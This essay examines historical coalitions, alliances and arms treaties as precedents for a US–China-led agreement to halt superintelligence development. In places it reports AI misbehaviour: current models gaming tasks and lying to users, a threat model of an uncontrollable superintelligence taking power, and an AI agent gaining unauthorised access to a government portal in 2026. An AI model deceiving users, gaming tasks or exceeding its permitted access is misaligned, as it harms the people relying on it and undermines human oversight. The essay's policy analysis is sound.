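# Historical defensive coalitions among states and what they imply for an agreement to restrain dangerous AI development

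## What a defensive coalition is, and why one is proposed for AI

A defensive coalition is a group of states, often including rivals, that join to defeat or contain one urgent shared threat. The United States and the Soviet Union formed such a coalition against Nazi Germany while each remained hostile to the other's system of government. Since 2025, several authors have proposed that states form a coalition to stop or limit the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that substantially exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. To show that governments could do this, these authors cite wartime coalitions, standing alliances, arms treaties and rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. Those arrangements had different aims, so a case that supports one part of an AI agreement can be irrelevant to another.

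### Four kinds of precedent

Military scholars use "coalition" narrowly. Weitsman (2011), in *Wartime Alliances versus Coalition Warfare*, describes coalitions as ad hoc understandings that states make for one mission and dissolve when it is over. One of her two main cases is the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. Iraq invaded on 2 August 1990, and within months American, Saudi, British, French, Egyptian and Syrian forces had joined against it. By the end, 38 countries had supplied nearly 800,000 troops, about 540,000 of them American. The partners wanted to reverse an invasion that everyone could see had happened, and they could tell when they had finished.

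An alliance is a treaty commitment to help a member that is attacked. States usually sign one in peacetime and expect it to outlast any single crisis. Twelve countries founded NATO in April 1949 to deter the Soviet Union, and under Article 5 of their treaty the members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Each member still chooses its own response, because the United States refused during the drafting to promise that it would send troops automatically. According to NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5*, the members have invoked the article once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It is hard to judge whether an alliance has worked, because success means that no attack occurs. The absence of a Soviet invasion is equally consistent with NATO having deterred one and with the Soviet Union never having intended one.

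In an arms control agreement, rivals limit weapons that they hold or could build. *Does Arms Control Have a Future?* cites the early theorist Hedley Bull, who counted as arms control any military restraint between potential enemies for a common purpose, even while their other goals conflict. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the most widely used definition in 1961. In the passage reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), they start from the interests that enemies share: avoiding a war that neither wants, spending less on the competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. Arms control does not require an outside enemy. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 6 February 1922, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, France and Italy limited their own construction of battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers. They did not limit the number of cruisers,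 destroyers or submarines, according to the U.S. Navy's *Washington Naval Treaty*, and a race to build cruisers followed.

A nonproliferation regime is the set of treaties, supplier rules and inspections that keep a dangerous technology from spreading to more states. The central treaty for nuclear weapons is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970 and now with 191 parties. The nuclear-armed parties promise not to hand over weapons or help others make them, the other parties promise not to acquire them, and all parties keep access to peaceful nuclear technology. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) modelled the preamble of a draft AI treaty on the NPT. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers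 of advanced AI, and they openly acknowledge the NPT's gaps. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them too after signing and withdrawing.

The categories overlap. Weitsman points out that after NATO's slow decision-making in the former Yugoslavia, the United States fought its later wars with many of the same allies but recruited them individually, outside NATO's procedures. The more important difference for AI is whether members give up something of their own. Members of a wartime coalition or an alliance spend money and lives against an outsider but keep their own arsenals, while members of an arms control agreement accept limits on themselves. Under the NPT, most members permanently renounced nuclear weapons while a few kept theirs.

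### The danger the AI proposals address

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the order covers exactly the technologies that already fell under the legal definition of AI. US official statements since then therefore use "super intelligence", or SI, for ordinary AI, including a government website that answers questions about public services. SI in this sense is different from ASI, and people disagree about whether anyone will build ASI soon.

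The proposals stem from a fear that humans will lose control of AI. Engineers create a modern AI model by running a training process that adjusts its weights, which are hundreds of billions of numbers or more, until its outputs score well. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will pursue in a new situation. Scher and colleagues conclude that nobody knows how to give such a system a chosen goal. They argue that a system with the wrong goals and abilities far beyond ours could permanently take power from humanity, either to stop people from building a competitor or as a side effect of pursuing something else. As evidence, they cite current models that exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it.

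That evidence is good support for the claim that training is unreliable, but weaker support for the claim that a much more capable system would escape control. Nobody has been able to test the second claim, and experts disagree about it. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction once AI outperforms humans at every task. Most respondents put the chance lower, though 10% would be an extraordinary risk for a government to accept. Some senior people in the industry are also worried. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a vastly more capable superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

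A state that halts dangerous AI development alone gains very little safety, because its rivals can carry on. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint American and Chinese pause, with no enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. If a rival then builds an ASI that nobody can control, the cautious state perishes along with everyone else, having also given up the income and military uses of AI in the meantime. If the rival can control its ASI, the cautious state is at the rival's mercy. Even worried developers therefore have a reason to continue. Elon Musk, as Scher and colleagues note, has suggested that he joined the race because it would go on without him.

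A government convinced that any ASI would be uncontrollable has no motive to cheat on a ban, since its own population would die too. It mainly needs assurance that the others are stopping. Cooperation is much harder when a government expects to control ASI, because it then thinks the gains are worth cheating for. The number of inspectors and threats a coalition needs therefore depends heavily on what its members believe. At present, the leading powers are not worried enough to stop.

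### Training compute, AI chips and the MIRI draft

A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, that computers perform to train it. Developers train models on specialised AI chips, which are commonly counted in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, which performs up to 989 trillion operations a second in a standard number format. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At full speed, one H100 would need almost 130 years to do that, and ten thousand would need about five days. Real clusters would take longer because they run well below full speed.

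Many proposals begin with hardware because frontier training takes thousands of expensive physical components from a concentrated supply chain, and governments can hope to find and count them. A finished model is much harder to contain, because anyone who obtains its weights can copy them. Scher and colleagues also use an estimate that, as algorithms improve, the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a developer could match today's result with about 1/243 of the compute, so a fixed cap on training compute would restrain developers less and less unless members also restricted research or lowered the cap.

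The MIRI draft agreement, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, would establish a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would promise not to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) and to prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from building it. They would prohibit training above a fixed amount of compute, restrict research that leads toward ASI, and keep large groups of AI chips in facilities that inspectors monitor. They would also deny chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members and respond to a forbidden project with measures ranging from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting the project. The agreement would stay in force until the world can develop ASI safely, which may take decades.

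The proposed coalition resembles several precedents. Members limit themselves, as in arms control, and withhold key inputs from holdouts (states that stay outside and remain free to do what members have given up), as in nonproliferation. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) nevertheless recommends the wartime coalition as the overall model, because a grave enough threat can bring even enemies together. That model fits only loosely, since ASI is not an invading army and the companies closest to building it belong to the prospective members. The NPT is not a very close match either, because its parties were containing a weapon that already existed. Scher and colleagues cite the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons as a precedent for banning something in advance. Its parties may not use or transfer lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. But an ASI ban would have to stop everyone everywhere from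 testing ASI or making it by accident, and the protocol does not attempt this for lasers.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their draft does not exist, and events in 2026 mostly support this. The AI coalition that the United States leads protects supply chains. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration committing them to act together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). China's foreign ministry responded that it opposes closed and exclusive groupings. In September, American and Chinese officials had discussed an emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents, but it was still not operating two months later. When Trump and Xi met in November, they agreed that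 humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

### What a precedent can prove

A precedent most easily shows that something is possible, because one case is enough. For example, if American and Syrian troops served in the same coalition, hostility between governments does not always prevent joint action. Scher and colleagues make about the same claim for their own examples, writing that precedent shows a plan can be carried out but not that it will be effective.

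Learning how often a mechanism works requires counting all the attempts, including the failures, and the occasions when states could have tried it but did not. Historians have only a handful of cases for most of the mechanisms that matter here, and those cases differ from one another in many ways.

A precedent may also only help people picture an unfamiliar arrangement. MIRI's essay calls this use analogy and distinguishes it from precedent proper. A good analogy can be valuable in a negotiation, but it is not evidence that the arrangement would hold, even though a vivid one easily feels like evidence.

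The main risk in drawing lessons from past coalitions is choosing only the successes. MIRI's essay lists seven coalitions of former or current rivals, from the Greek cities that resisted Persia in 481 BC to the campaign against ISIS, and all seven formed. The list therefore can't show whether threatened rivals join forces nearly always or one time in a hundred. That would require also counting the cases in which rivals saw a common danger and failed to combine, or combined too late, and the essay includes none.

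How well the NPT has worked still depends on the standard for success. The treaty was meant to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and four nuclear-armed states outside it is a respectable result for that goal. Scher and colleagues hold that nobody may build an ASI even once, and under a standard that strict, each of those four states would count as a failure.

Arguments of this kind draw mostly on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that take lessons for AI from it. These works draw on four areas: the first attempts to control the atom, Cold War strategy, international institutions and treaties, and the safety regulation of nuclear power. Several propose controlling AI chips the way governments control fissile material. Many discuss an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.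 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the claim that rivals will deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

Most works that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, because software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, private companies do much of the development, and the IAEA itself has had trouble with enforcement. Some scholars doubt that anyone could verify an AI treaty to nuclear standards, but Mauricio Baker thinks the problem is manageable if inspectors focus on hardware and governments prepare the methods early. Scholars also disagree about the lessons of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to place all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body, which the Soviet Union rejected. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues read the rejection as a warning against any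 plan that locks in one country's lead, and they argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Zaidi and Dafoe are somewhat encouraged that governments considered such a radical plan at all.

Hatz concludes that the analogy remains useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts for describing strategic rivalry, offers warnings from approaches that failed, and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. This defence is fair but limited, since making a proposal discussable does not show that it would work. Her selection also leans toward authors who find the comparison productive, because she left out works that made no recommendations for AI or did not engage closely with a nuclear case. She notes that several of these authors caution that their method relies on a single case, nuclear weapons, that nobody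 can rerun history without the policy in question, and that the surviving record may be biased.

The comparison between chips and uranium is a more careful use of history. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz covers, accept the general logic of controlling a scarce physical input and then check where it stops applying. Chips emit no radiation, so a hidden stock is harder to detect, and a developer can release a trained model's weights for anyone to download, which has no nuclear equivalent. Any mechanism taken from an earlier coalition needs the same examination of what made it work, where it failed, and whether AI shares the conditions it depended on.

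## How rivals come to join against a common threat

A coalition to restrain dangerous AI first needs rivals to join, above all the United States and China. Political scientists have argued for decades about when threatened states join forces, and the historical record is more mixed than the famous successes suggest.

### What a state weighs before it joins

Stephen Walt gave the best-known account in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). His balance-of-threat theory holds that states combine against whichever state threatens them most, whereas earlier theorists held that they combine against the strongest. In his account, how threatening a state seems depends on its total resources, how close it is, its ability to attack, and how aggressive others believe it to be. This explains why most of Western Europe sided with the United States in the Cold War although the Soviet Union was the weaker superpower.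 Soviet troops stood in the middle of Germany, and West European governments feared Soviet intentions more than American ones.

A threatened state can also bandwagon, or side with the dangerous power in the hope of mercy or a share of the spoils. Walt examined 36 alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that states balanced against threats far more often than they bandwagoned. He expected bandwagoning mainly from weak states that had no useful allies available.

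A third choice is to leave the fighting to others, which Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder examined as "buck-passing" in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990). It can tempt even governments that fully understand the danger. Suppose a state would lose 100 units if it were conquered and 10 if it fought alongside its neighbours. If its help cuts the aggressor's chance of winning from 50% to 30%, its expected loss from conquest falls by 20, so joining is worthwhile. If it expects its neighbours to manage without it, so that its help only cuts the chance from 10% to 5%, its expected loss from conquest falls by just 5, and it is better off staying out. But each neighbour can reason the same way, and if they all do, the aggressor can fight them one at a time.

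Christensen and Snyder argued that a state's choice between joining its allies against a threat and leaving the fighting to others depends on whether its government thinks attackers or defenders have the advantage. In 1914 European governments expected quick offensives to decide the war. None could risk an ally's collapse, so each followed its allies into the fighting. In the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union expected defenders to hold out for a long time, and each hoped the others would exhaust Germany first.

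### MIRI's argument and its seven cases

MIRI's essay on coalitions responds to doubts that states would accept an expensive agreement with their rivals. It argues that ASI is at least as serious a threat as the Nazis were, and that governments facing such a threat must set aside their old grievances. A coalition also makes each member more confident that the effort will succeed, and so more willing to pay for it. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States over 40% of its annual GDP. MIRI expects stopping ASI to cost far less, but uses the figure to show what governments will spend when they think their survival is at stake.

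MIRI also argues that a coalition must defeat this threat, not just deter it, because some governments and companies may want the wealth and power of ASI too badly for any punishment to deter them. The members must therefore make it impossible for anyone to build ASI by unsafe methods. This goes further than nonproliferation because the ban would also bind the great powers. Members would use the halt to prepare for what follows, as the Allies did when they designed the postwar financial system at Bretton Woods while still at war.

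The essay cites seven coalitions as evidence for this. Most of the partners joined forces only after the common enemy had attacked, and this timing matters a great deal for AI.

| Coalition | Hostile partners | When the enemy struck | When the partners joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellenic League | Athens and Aegina | 490 BC, then 480 BC | 481 BC |
| Holy League | Venice and Spain | Ottoman landing on Cyprus, July 1570 | May 1571 |
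| Crimean War alliance | Britain and France, enemies until 1815 | Russian occupation of Ottoman vassal states, July 1853 | Spring 1854 |
| Allies, First World War | Russia and Japan, at war in 1904–05 | Summer 1914 | France and Russia by 1894, Japan in August 1914, Italy in 1915 |
| Second United Front | Chinese Nationalists and Communists | Manchuria, 1931; the rest of China, July 1937 | Truce in December 1936, formal terms in September 1937 |
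| Allies, Second World War | Britain and the United States with the Soviet Union | Poland, 1939; Soviet Union, June 1941 | July 1941 to January 1942 |
| Coalition against ISIS | The United States and Iran, in parallel | Fall of Mosul, June 2014 | September 2014 |

Some of these examples are weaker than they look. Iran fought ISIS but never belonged to the American-led coalition. Italy entered the First World War after Britain, France and Russia secretly promised it Austrian territory, so it joined at least as much for gain as out of fear.

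### The Greek cities, 481 BC

Of the seven coalitions, the Hellenic League gives the most reason to hope that one can form in time. In 490 BC a Persian force destroyed the Greek city of Eretria and landed at Marathon, where the Athenians beat it. The Persian king Xerxes later spent years preparing a much larger invasion. His engineers cut a canal through the Athos peninsula for his fleet, and his envoys toured Greece demanding earth and water as tokens of submission. In 481 BC, the year before Xerxes marched into Greece, delegates from the cities that meant to resist met, agreed to end their wars with one another, and sent spies to Asia to look at the Persian army.

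Athens and Aegina are a better example of fierce rivals joining against Persia than Athens and Sparta, the pair MIRI presents. Herodotus, the main ancient source, names the war between Athens and the island of Aegina as the most serious quarrel that the delegates ended. Athens had built its new fleet for that war. Athens and Sparta's great contest for the leadership of Greece came mostly after the Persian defeat. In 490 BC Sparta had agreed to help Athens, though its troops reached Marathon too late for the battle.

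Several things made it easier than usual for the Greeks to join together. They could see Persia's preparations and had already survived one attack. Athens and Sparta had little hope of mercy, because by Herodotus' account both had killed the envoys of the previous Persian king. Athens supplied more ships than any other city, but it gave up its claim to command at sea because the other allies refused to serve under an Athenian.

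Most Greek communities still stayed out. The victory monument at Delphi names 31 of the several hundred in Greece. Argos, which had recently lost a war to Sparta, asked for a thirty-year truce and half the command, then remained neutral when Sparta would not agree. The ruler of Syracuse offered a large force on condition that he lead it, and the allies turned him down. Corcyra manned sixty ships and, according to Herodotus, kept them waiting off the Peloponnese to see who would win. Thebes joined Persia after the Persian army broke through at Thermopylae. Although they shared a language and faced the same threat, some Greek states balanced against Persia, some passed the buck and some bandwagoned.

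### China, 1936–1937

In China, the danger from Japan was plain for years before the Nationalists and Communists joined against it. The Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek turned on his Communist partners in 1927, and his forces killed thousands of them. After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, Chiang still put the civil war first because he believed he had to unify the country before he could fight Japan. He kept sending armies against the Communists for another five years.

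One of Chiang Kai-shek's own generals, Zhang Xueliang, forced him to stop fighting the Communists. Zhang's troops came from Manchuria and wanted to fight the Japanese, who had occupied it. When Chiang flew to Xi'an in December 1936 to press for another campaign against the Communists, Zhang and a fellow general took him prisoner. The Communists had good reason to want Chiang dead, but Moscow urged them to settle because Stalin wanted a united China that would keep Japan busy. Chiang was freed after two weeks, having given verbal assurances but signed nothing.

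The truce held, but the two parties agreed on formal terms only after Japan launched a full invasion in July 1937. The Communist army then joined the national forces under its own commanders, and in September the Nationalist government published the Communists' declaration of unity. A shared enemy was not enough to unite the parties without a kidnapping, pressure from a foreign patron and finally an invasion. Their armies were fighting each other again by January 1941.

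### Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, 1941

Winston Churchill backed armed intervention against the Bolsheviks after the Russian Revolution and remained a committed anti-communist. In August 1939 Stalin signed a pact with Hitler that secretly divided Eastern Europe between them. The Soviet Union then supplied Germany with oil and grain while Germany was at war with Britain. In early 1940 British and French planners considered bombing the Soviet oilfields to cut off the oil.

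Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, and Churchill promised help in a broadcast the same evening. He stood by everything he had said about communism, but argued that Hitler wanted to defeat Russia so that he could turn back to Britain, and that Russia's danger was therefore Britain's too. On 12 July the British and Soviet governments agreed to support each other and not to make a separate peace.

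The United States joined the coalition in stages. Congress authorised aid to Britain in March 1941, before anyone had attacked American territory, and Roosevelt extended the programme to the Soviet Union in November. The United States entered the war only when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December and Germany declared war four days later. On 1 January 1942 the three governments and 23 others signed a declaration pledging their full resources to the war.

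MIRI relies most heavily on this case. It is strong evidence that bitter enemies can cooperate within weeks once they face the same attacker, but much weaker evidence that they will do so in time. The Soviet Union profited from its deal with Germany until the night of the invasion, and Stalin had dismissed repeated warnings of the attack.

### When threatened states did not combine

The European powers formed seven coalitions against France between 1792 and 1815, and the first five failed. Prussia left the First Coalition in 1795 and stayed neutral for about a decade. In 1805 it stood aside while Napoleon defeated Austria and Russia, then accepted Hanover from him. A year later it fought him with little help nearby and lost its army in a few weeks. Russia made peace and allied with France in 1807, and in 1812 Prussia and Austria both supplied troops for Napoleon's invasion of Russia. Britain,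 Russia, Prussia and Austria all fought him at the same time only in 1813, when he was still a threat but the invasion had destroyed most of his army and left him weak enough to defeat.

In the 1930s Germany's neighbours had several warnings. Hitler announced rearmament in 1935, sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, annexed Austria in March 1938 and occupied Prague a year later. France and the Soviet Union signed a pact in 1935 but never agreed on military plans. When British, French and Soviet officers finally met in Moscow in August 1939, the Soviets asked whether their army could cross Poland to reach the Germans. Poland refused, fearing that the Red Army would never leave. Within days, Stalin accepted Hitler's offer of a non-aggression pact.

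Christensen and Snyder's explanation fits much of this. Britain and France trusted in fortifications and a long blockade, and Stalin expected the western powers and Germany to wear each other down. All three badly misjudged how long France would last, which was only six weeks. Poland refused for a different reason. The Poles understood the German threat, but they also feared the Soviet Union, which was offering to help. A government that has to open its territory to a rival takes a risk, however frightening the common enemy is.

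Paul Schroeder, a historian of European diplomacy, made a broader objection in *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (1994). He thought political scientists had read balancing into cases where it had not occurred. He found that states often hid from a threat by declaring neutrality or hoping it would pass them by. Many, especially smaller states, bandwagoned, and every great power except Britain was France's ally for a considerable time during the Napoleonic wars. Others tried to "transcend" the problem by building rules and institutions that would remove the source of the conflict. In his view, states usually turned to balancing when the alternatives had failed.

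Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman replied in 1995 that balance-of-power theorists had never claimed that every threatened state resists. Their theory concerns the eventual defeat of would-be conquerors, so it can be right even if states often hide or delay first. That defence is reasonable, but it offers little reassurance about AI. Europe could defeat Napoleon with a sixth coalition after five had failed. MIRI believes there would be no second chance after the first uncontrolled ASI, so a tendency to combine eventually would be useless.

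Even the eventual defeat of conquerors may be peculiar to Europe. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth and eight colleagues presented eight case studies of international systems outside modern Europe, spanning more than 2,000 years. The cases include Assyria in the ancient Near East, the Greek cities and Persia, Rome's rise in the Mediterranean, ancient India, China before its unification, the Aztec and Inca worlds, and East Asia under Chinese predominance. If balancing were a general tendency, these systems should have returned towards a balance whenever one state became too strong. Wohlforth and his colleagues found no such tendency, and in several cases one state took over.

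The rivals of Qin, the state that unified China in 221 BC, knew the danger and formed several alliances against it. Qin broke these up by offering members separate deals and bribing their officials, then conquered its last six rivals one by one in about a decade. Wohlforth and his colleagues trace failures of this kind to buck-passing, uncertainty about who the main threat was, and domestic politics. A conqueror's ability to govern the territory it took also mattered a great deal, because conquerors that lacked it tended to stop growing.

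The study tests whether systems return to balance, not whether a given government will join a given coalition. Some states in these systems did resist, but failed. The study also deals with rivals who wanted to conquer their neighbours, so we can't use it to estimate how often states would join against a danger like ASI. But it does show that we can't assume a great enough threat will produce an adequate coalition by itself.

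### Where the analogy with an invader breaks down

By Walt's criteria, an uncontrolled ASI as MIRI describes it would be about as threatening as anything could be. It would have enormous capabilities, distance would protect nobody, and defence might be hopeless. But its intentions are harder to judge than those of Xerxes, which were clear to the Greeks. Experts disagree about what an ASI would pursue and whether its developers could control it. MIRI accepts that critics can reasonably call the threat unclear, but says it will become clearer with time, hopefully soon enough for governments to act.

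The historical cases are not very reassuring, because governments usually recognised the threat when the enemy attacked, and on MIRI's premises nobody could organise a coalition after a successful attack by an ASI. The Hellenic League suggests a way around this, because the Greeks had already survived an attack at Marathon when they formed it. A serious but limited AI accident might also prompt governments to join together. Smaller incidents have already happened. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. But governments could draw the wrong lesson from such an event and conclude only that companies need better security.

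The danger also comes from the members' own companies, which their governments want to succeed. MIRI acknowledges that ASI is "not an external threat in the style of a hostile state", but says one can picture a data centre full of artificial geniuses as a hostile country. This may help officials imagine the danger, but instead of sending an army against foreigners, each government in an AI coalition would still have to restrain firms that employ its citizens, pay its taxes and supply its armed forces.

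ASI is both a threat and a prize, unlike Xerxes' army, which no Greek city hoped to own. The closest parallels are states that gained from an aggressor for a while, such as Prussia when it took Hanover and the Soviet Union when it shared Poland with Hitler. Both put off resisting and later fought on worse terms. MIRI grants that the lure of ASI will capture some powerful actors. In the scenario it finds plausible, either the United States or China is fairly confident that ASI would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. It is easy to imagine a coalition forming from there, but the essay explains much less about how two governments that now want to win the race would come to hold those beliefs.

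One reader who commented on the essay suggested that states might join to stop the spread of AI even if they do not believe it is hard to control, because an AI that faithfully obeys its owner would still be terrifying in the hands of an opponent or a reckless government. The commenter hoped that the United States and China would keep the technology from everyone further behind, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons, and would promise their allies a share of the benefits. The two countries might then come to see how hard AI is to control before either finished building it.

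This could give more governments a reason to join, but it also changes the kind of agreement they would be joining. If Washington mainly fears a Chinese AI that obeys Beijing, then the threat is China, and ASI is its weapon. The two rivals may still agree to limit themselves, as in arms control, but they have no common enemy. A pact that only keeps latecomers out would leave the two leaders free to race each other, which is what MIRI wants to prevent.

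Buck-passing also works a little differently for AI. A state without leading AI companies can enjoy the safety of a halt while others make the sacrifices. The United States and China cannot leave restraint to each other, because either could cause the disaster alone. This gives both an unusually strong reason to cooperate, if they believe the danger is real.

### How far Washington and Beijing see the same danger

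The American and Chinese governments do not seem to believe in a common threat from AI yet, though in 2026 they began to discuss some smaller dangers. In June the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was leading the American side in talks on AI with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Bessent said the risks they discussed included AI agents that behave in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state groups (Arab 48, 2026, *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"*). Both risks threaten the two governments alike, unlike the one he named in June.

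The talks led to an agreement during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month. The two governments' statements, both quoted by ChinaTechNews, are nearly identical. The two countries set up a channel for incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round in November. The White House text uses "super intelligence" throughout and the Chinese text uses "AI", although the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. Neither passage contains a commitment to limit anything. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to report.

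Trump explicitly opposed slowing AI development. He had asked American AI companies to keep up their pace to stay ahead of China, and before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. He added that China took the same position. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, welcomed dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance", in a post quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

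Trump's word is weak evidence of Chinese policy, but Beijing's own reaction supported it. When Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September for slower AI development, Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews. Each government treated a warning about a common danger as a ploy to help its rival. The tone later softened. Xi told Trump that the two countries should together guard against the malicious use of AI. He has also said repeatedly that AI must remain under human control, but that position is compatible with developing it as fast as possible.

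Bessent described the limits of this cooperation in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, but said they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). If American and Chinese engineers saw the same model misbehave in the same test, shared test methods could give their governments common evidence of the danger, which they lack now. Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

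Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI", in the English wording of China's state news agency, Xinhua (quoted in Rediff, 2026). The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but neither side announced a breakthrough. Earlier that week, China's commerce ministry had threatened to retaliate over the chip rules.

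The most specific result was the oral understanding on human control of military AI, which Bessent described in a television interview on 20 November. An unwritten understanding can hold for a time when both sides need it, as Chiang's verbal promise at Xi'an did. But this one deals with how armed forces use AI, so it would not stop a company from building a system that nobody can control. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

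Some American politicians see the danger as MIRI does. VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic House member, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban ASI. The administration had moved only slightly toward this view. Trump said in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that people needed to watch.

China and the United States confirmed another round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's UDN. Bessent had listed model testing, human control and incident alerts as topics for the dialogue. Officials can make progress on all three while both countries continue to race.

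## How rivals agree to limit their own weapons

Even rivals that both want to end an arms race can fail to agree on terms. They have to settle what to count, how much each side may have, who gives up what first, and what to leave unlimited. The main naval powers settled all of this for battleships in about three months in 1921–22. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to do so for atomic energy in 1946 but succeeded for missiles four decades later.

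### Battleships, 1922

After the First World War, the three largest navies, those of Britain, the United States and Japan, were entering a race to build warships. Japan planned eight new battleships and eight armoured cruisers, and its naval budget grew almost fivefold between 1917 and 1921. In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson proposed building more than 50 first-line ships, enough for the United States to overtake Britain. His successor, Warren Harding, invited the other powers to a conference in Washington. Harding's Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened it by listing the ships he wanted the three navies to scrap.

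The delegates chose to count capital ships, defined as warships, other than aircraft carriers, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. These were easy to count because a battleship took years to build and no shipyard could hide one. The delegates measured them by displacement, the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and supplies aboard but no fuel. The treaty text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) from Foreign Relations of the United States, gives each country two ceilings and a list of the capital ships it could keep for the time being.

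| | Capital ship ceiling (tons) | Aircraft carrier ceiling (tons) | Capital ships kept at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 18 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 22 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 10 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 10 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 10 |

The ceilings for the three main navies stood in a ratio of 5:5:3. They applied to each country's fleet after it had replaced its old ships, so Britain could start with 580,450 tons and shrink to its ceiling later. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

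The delegates also haggled over individual ships. Japan wanted to keep its new battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had listed for scrapping. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018), Japan kept it by scrapping more of its older ships, while the Americans finished two battleships that were over 90% complete and the British were allowed to build two new ones. Under the treaty, the Americans then had to scrap two older ships and the British four.

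The three main navies disarmed at the same time, so none had to go first and hope that the others would follow. Each had six months after the treaty took effect to make its surplus ships useless for war, by removing the guns, ammunition, radio and other listed equipment, and eighteen months to finish scrapping them.

### Why the three naval powers accepted

All three governments wanted to save money. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) describes an American public deep in recession and hostile to military spending, and a president who thought arms limitation would win votes. The British government had told its armed forces in 1919 to assume that there would be no great war for ten years. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had designed the new fleet himself but concluded that the country could not afford it.

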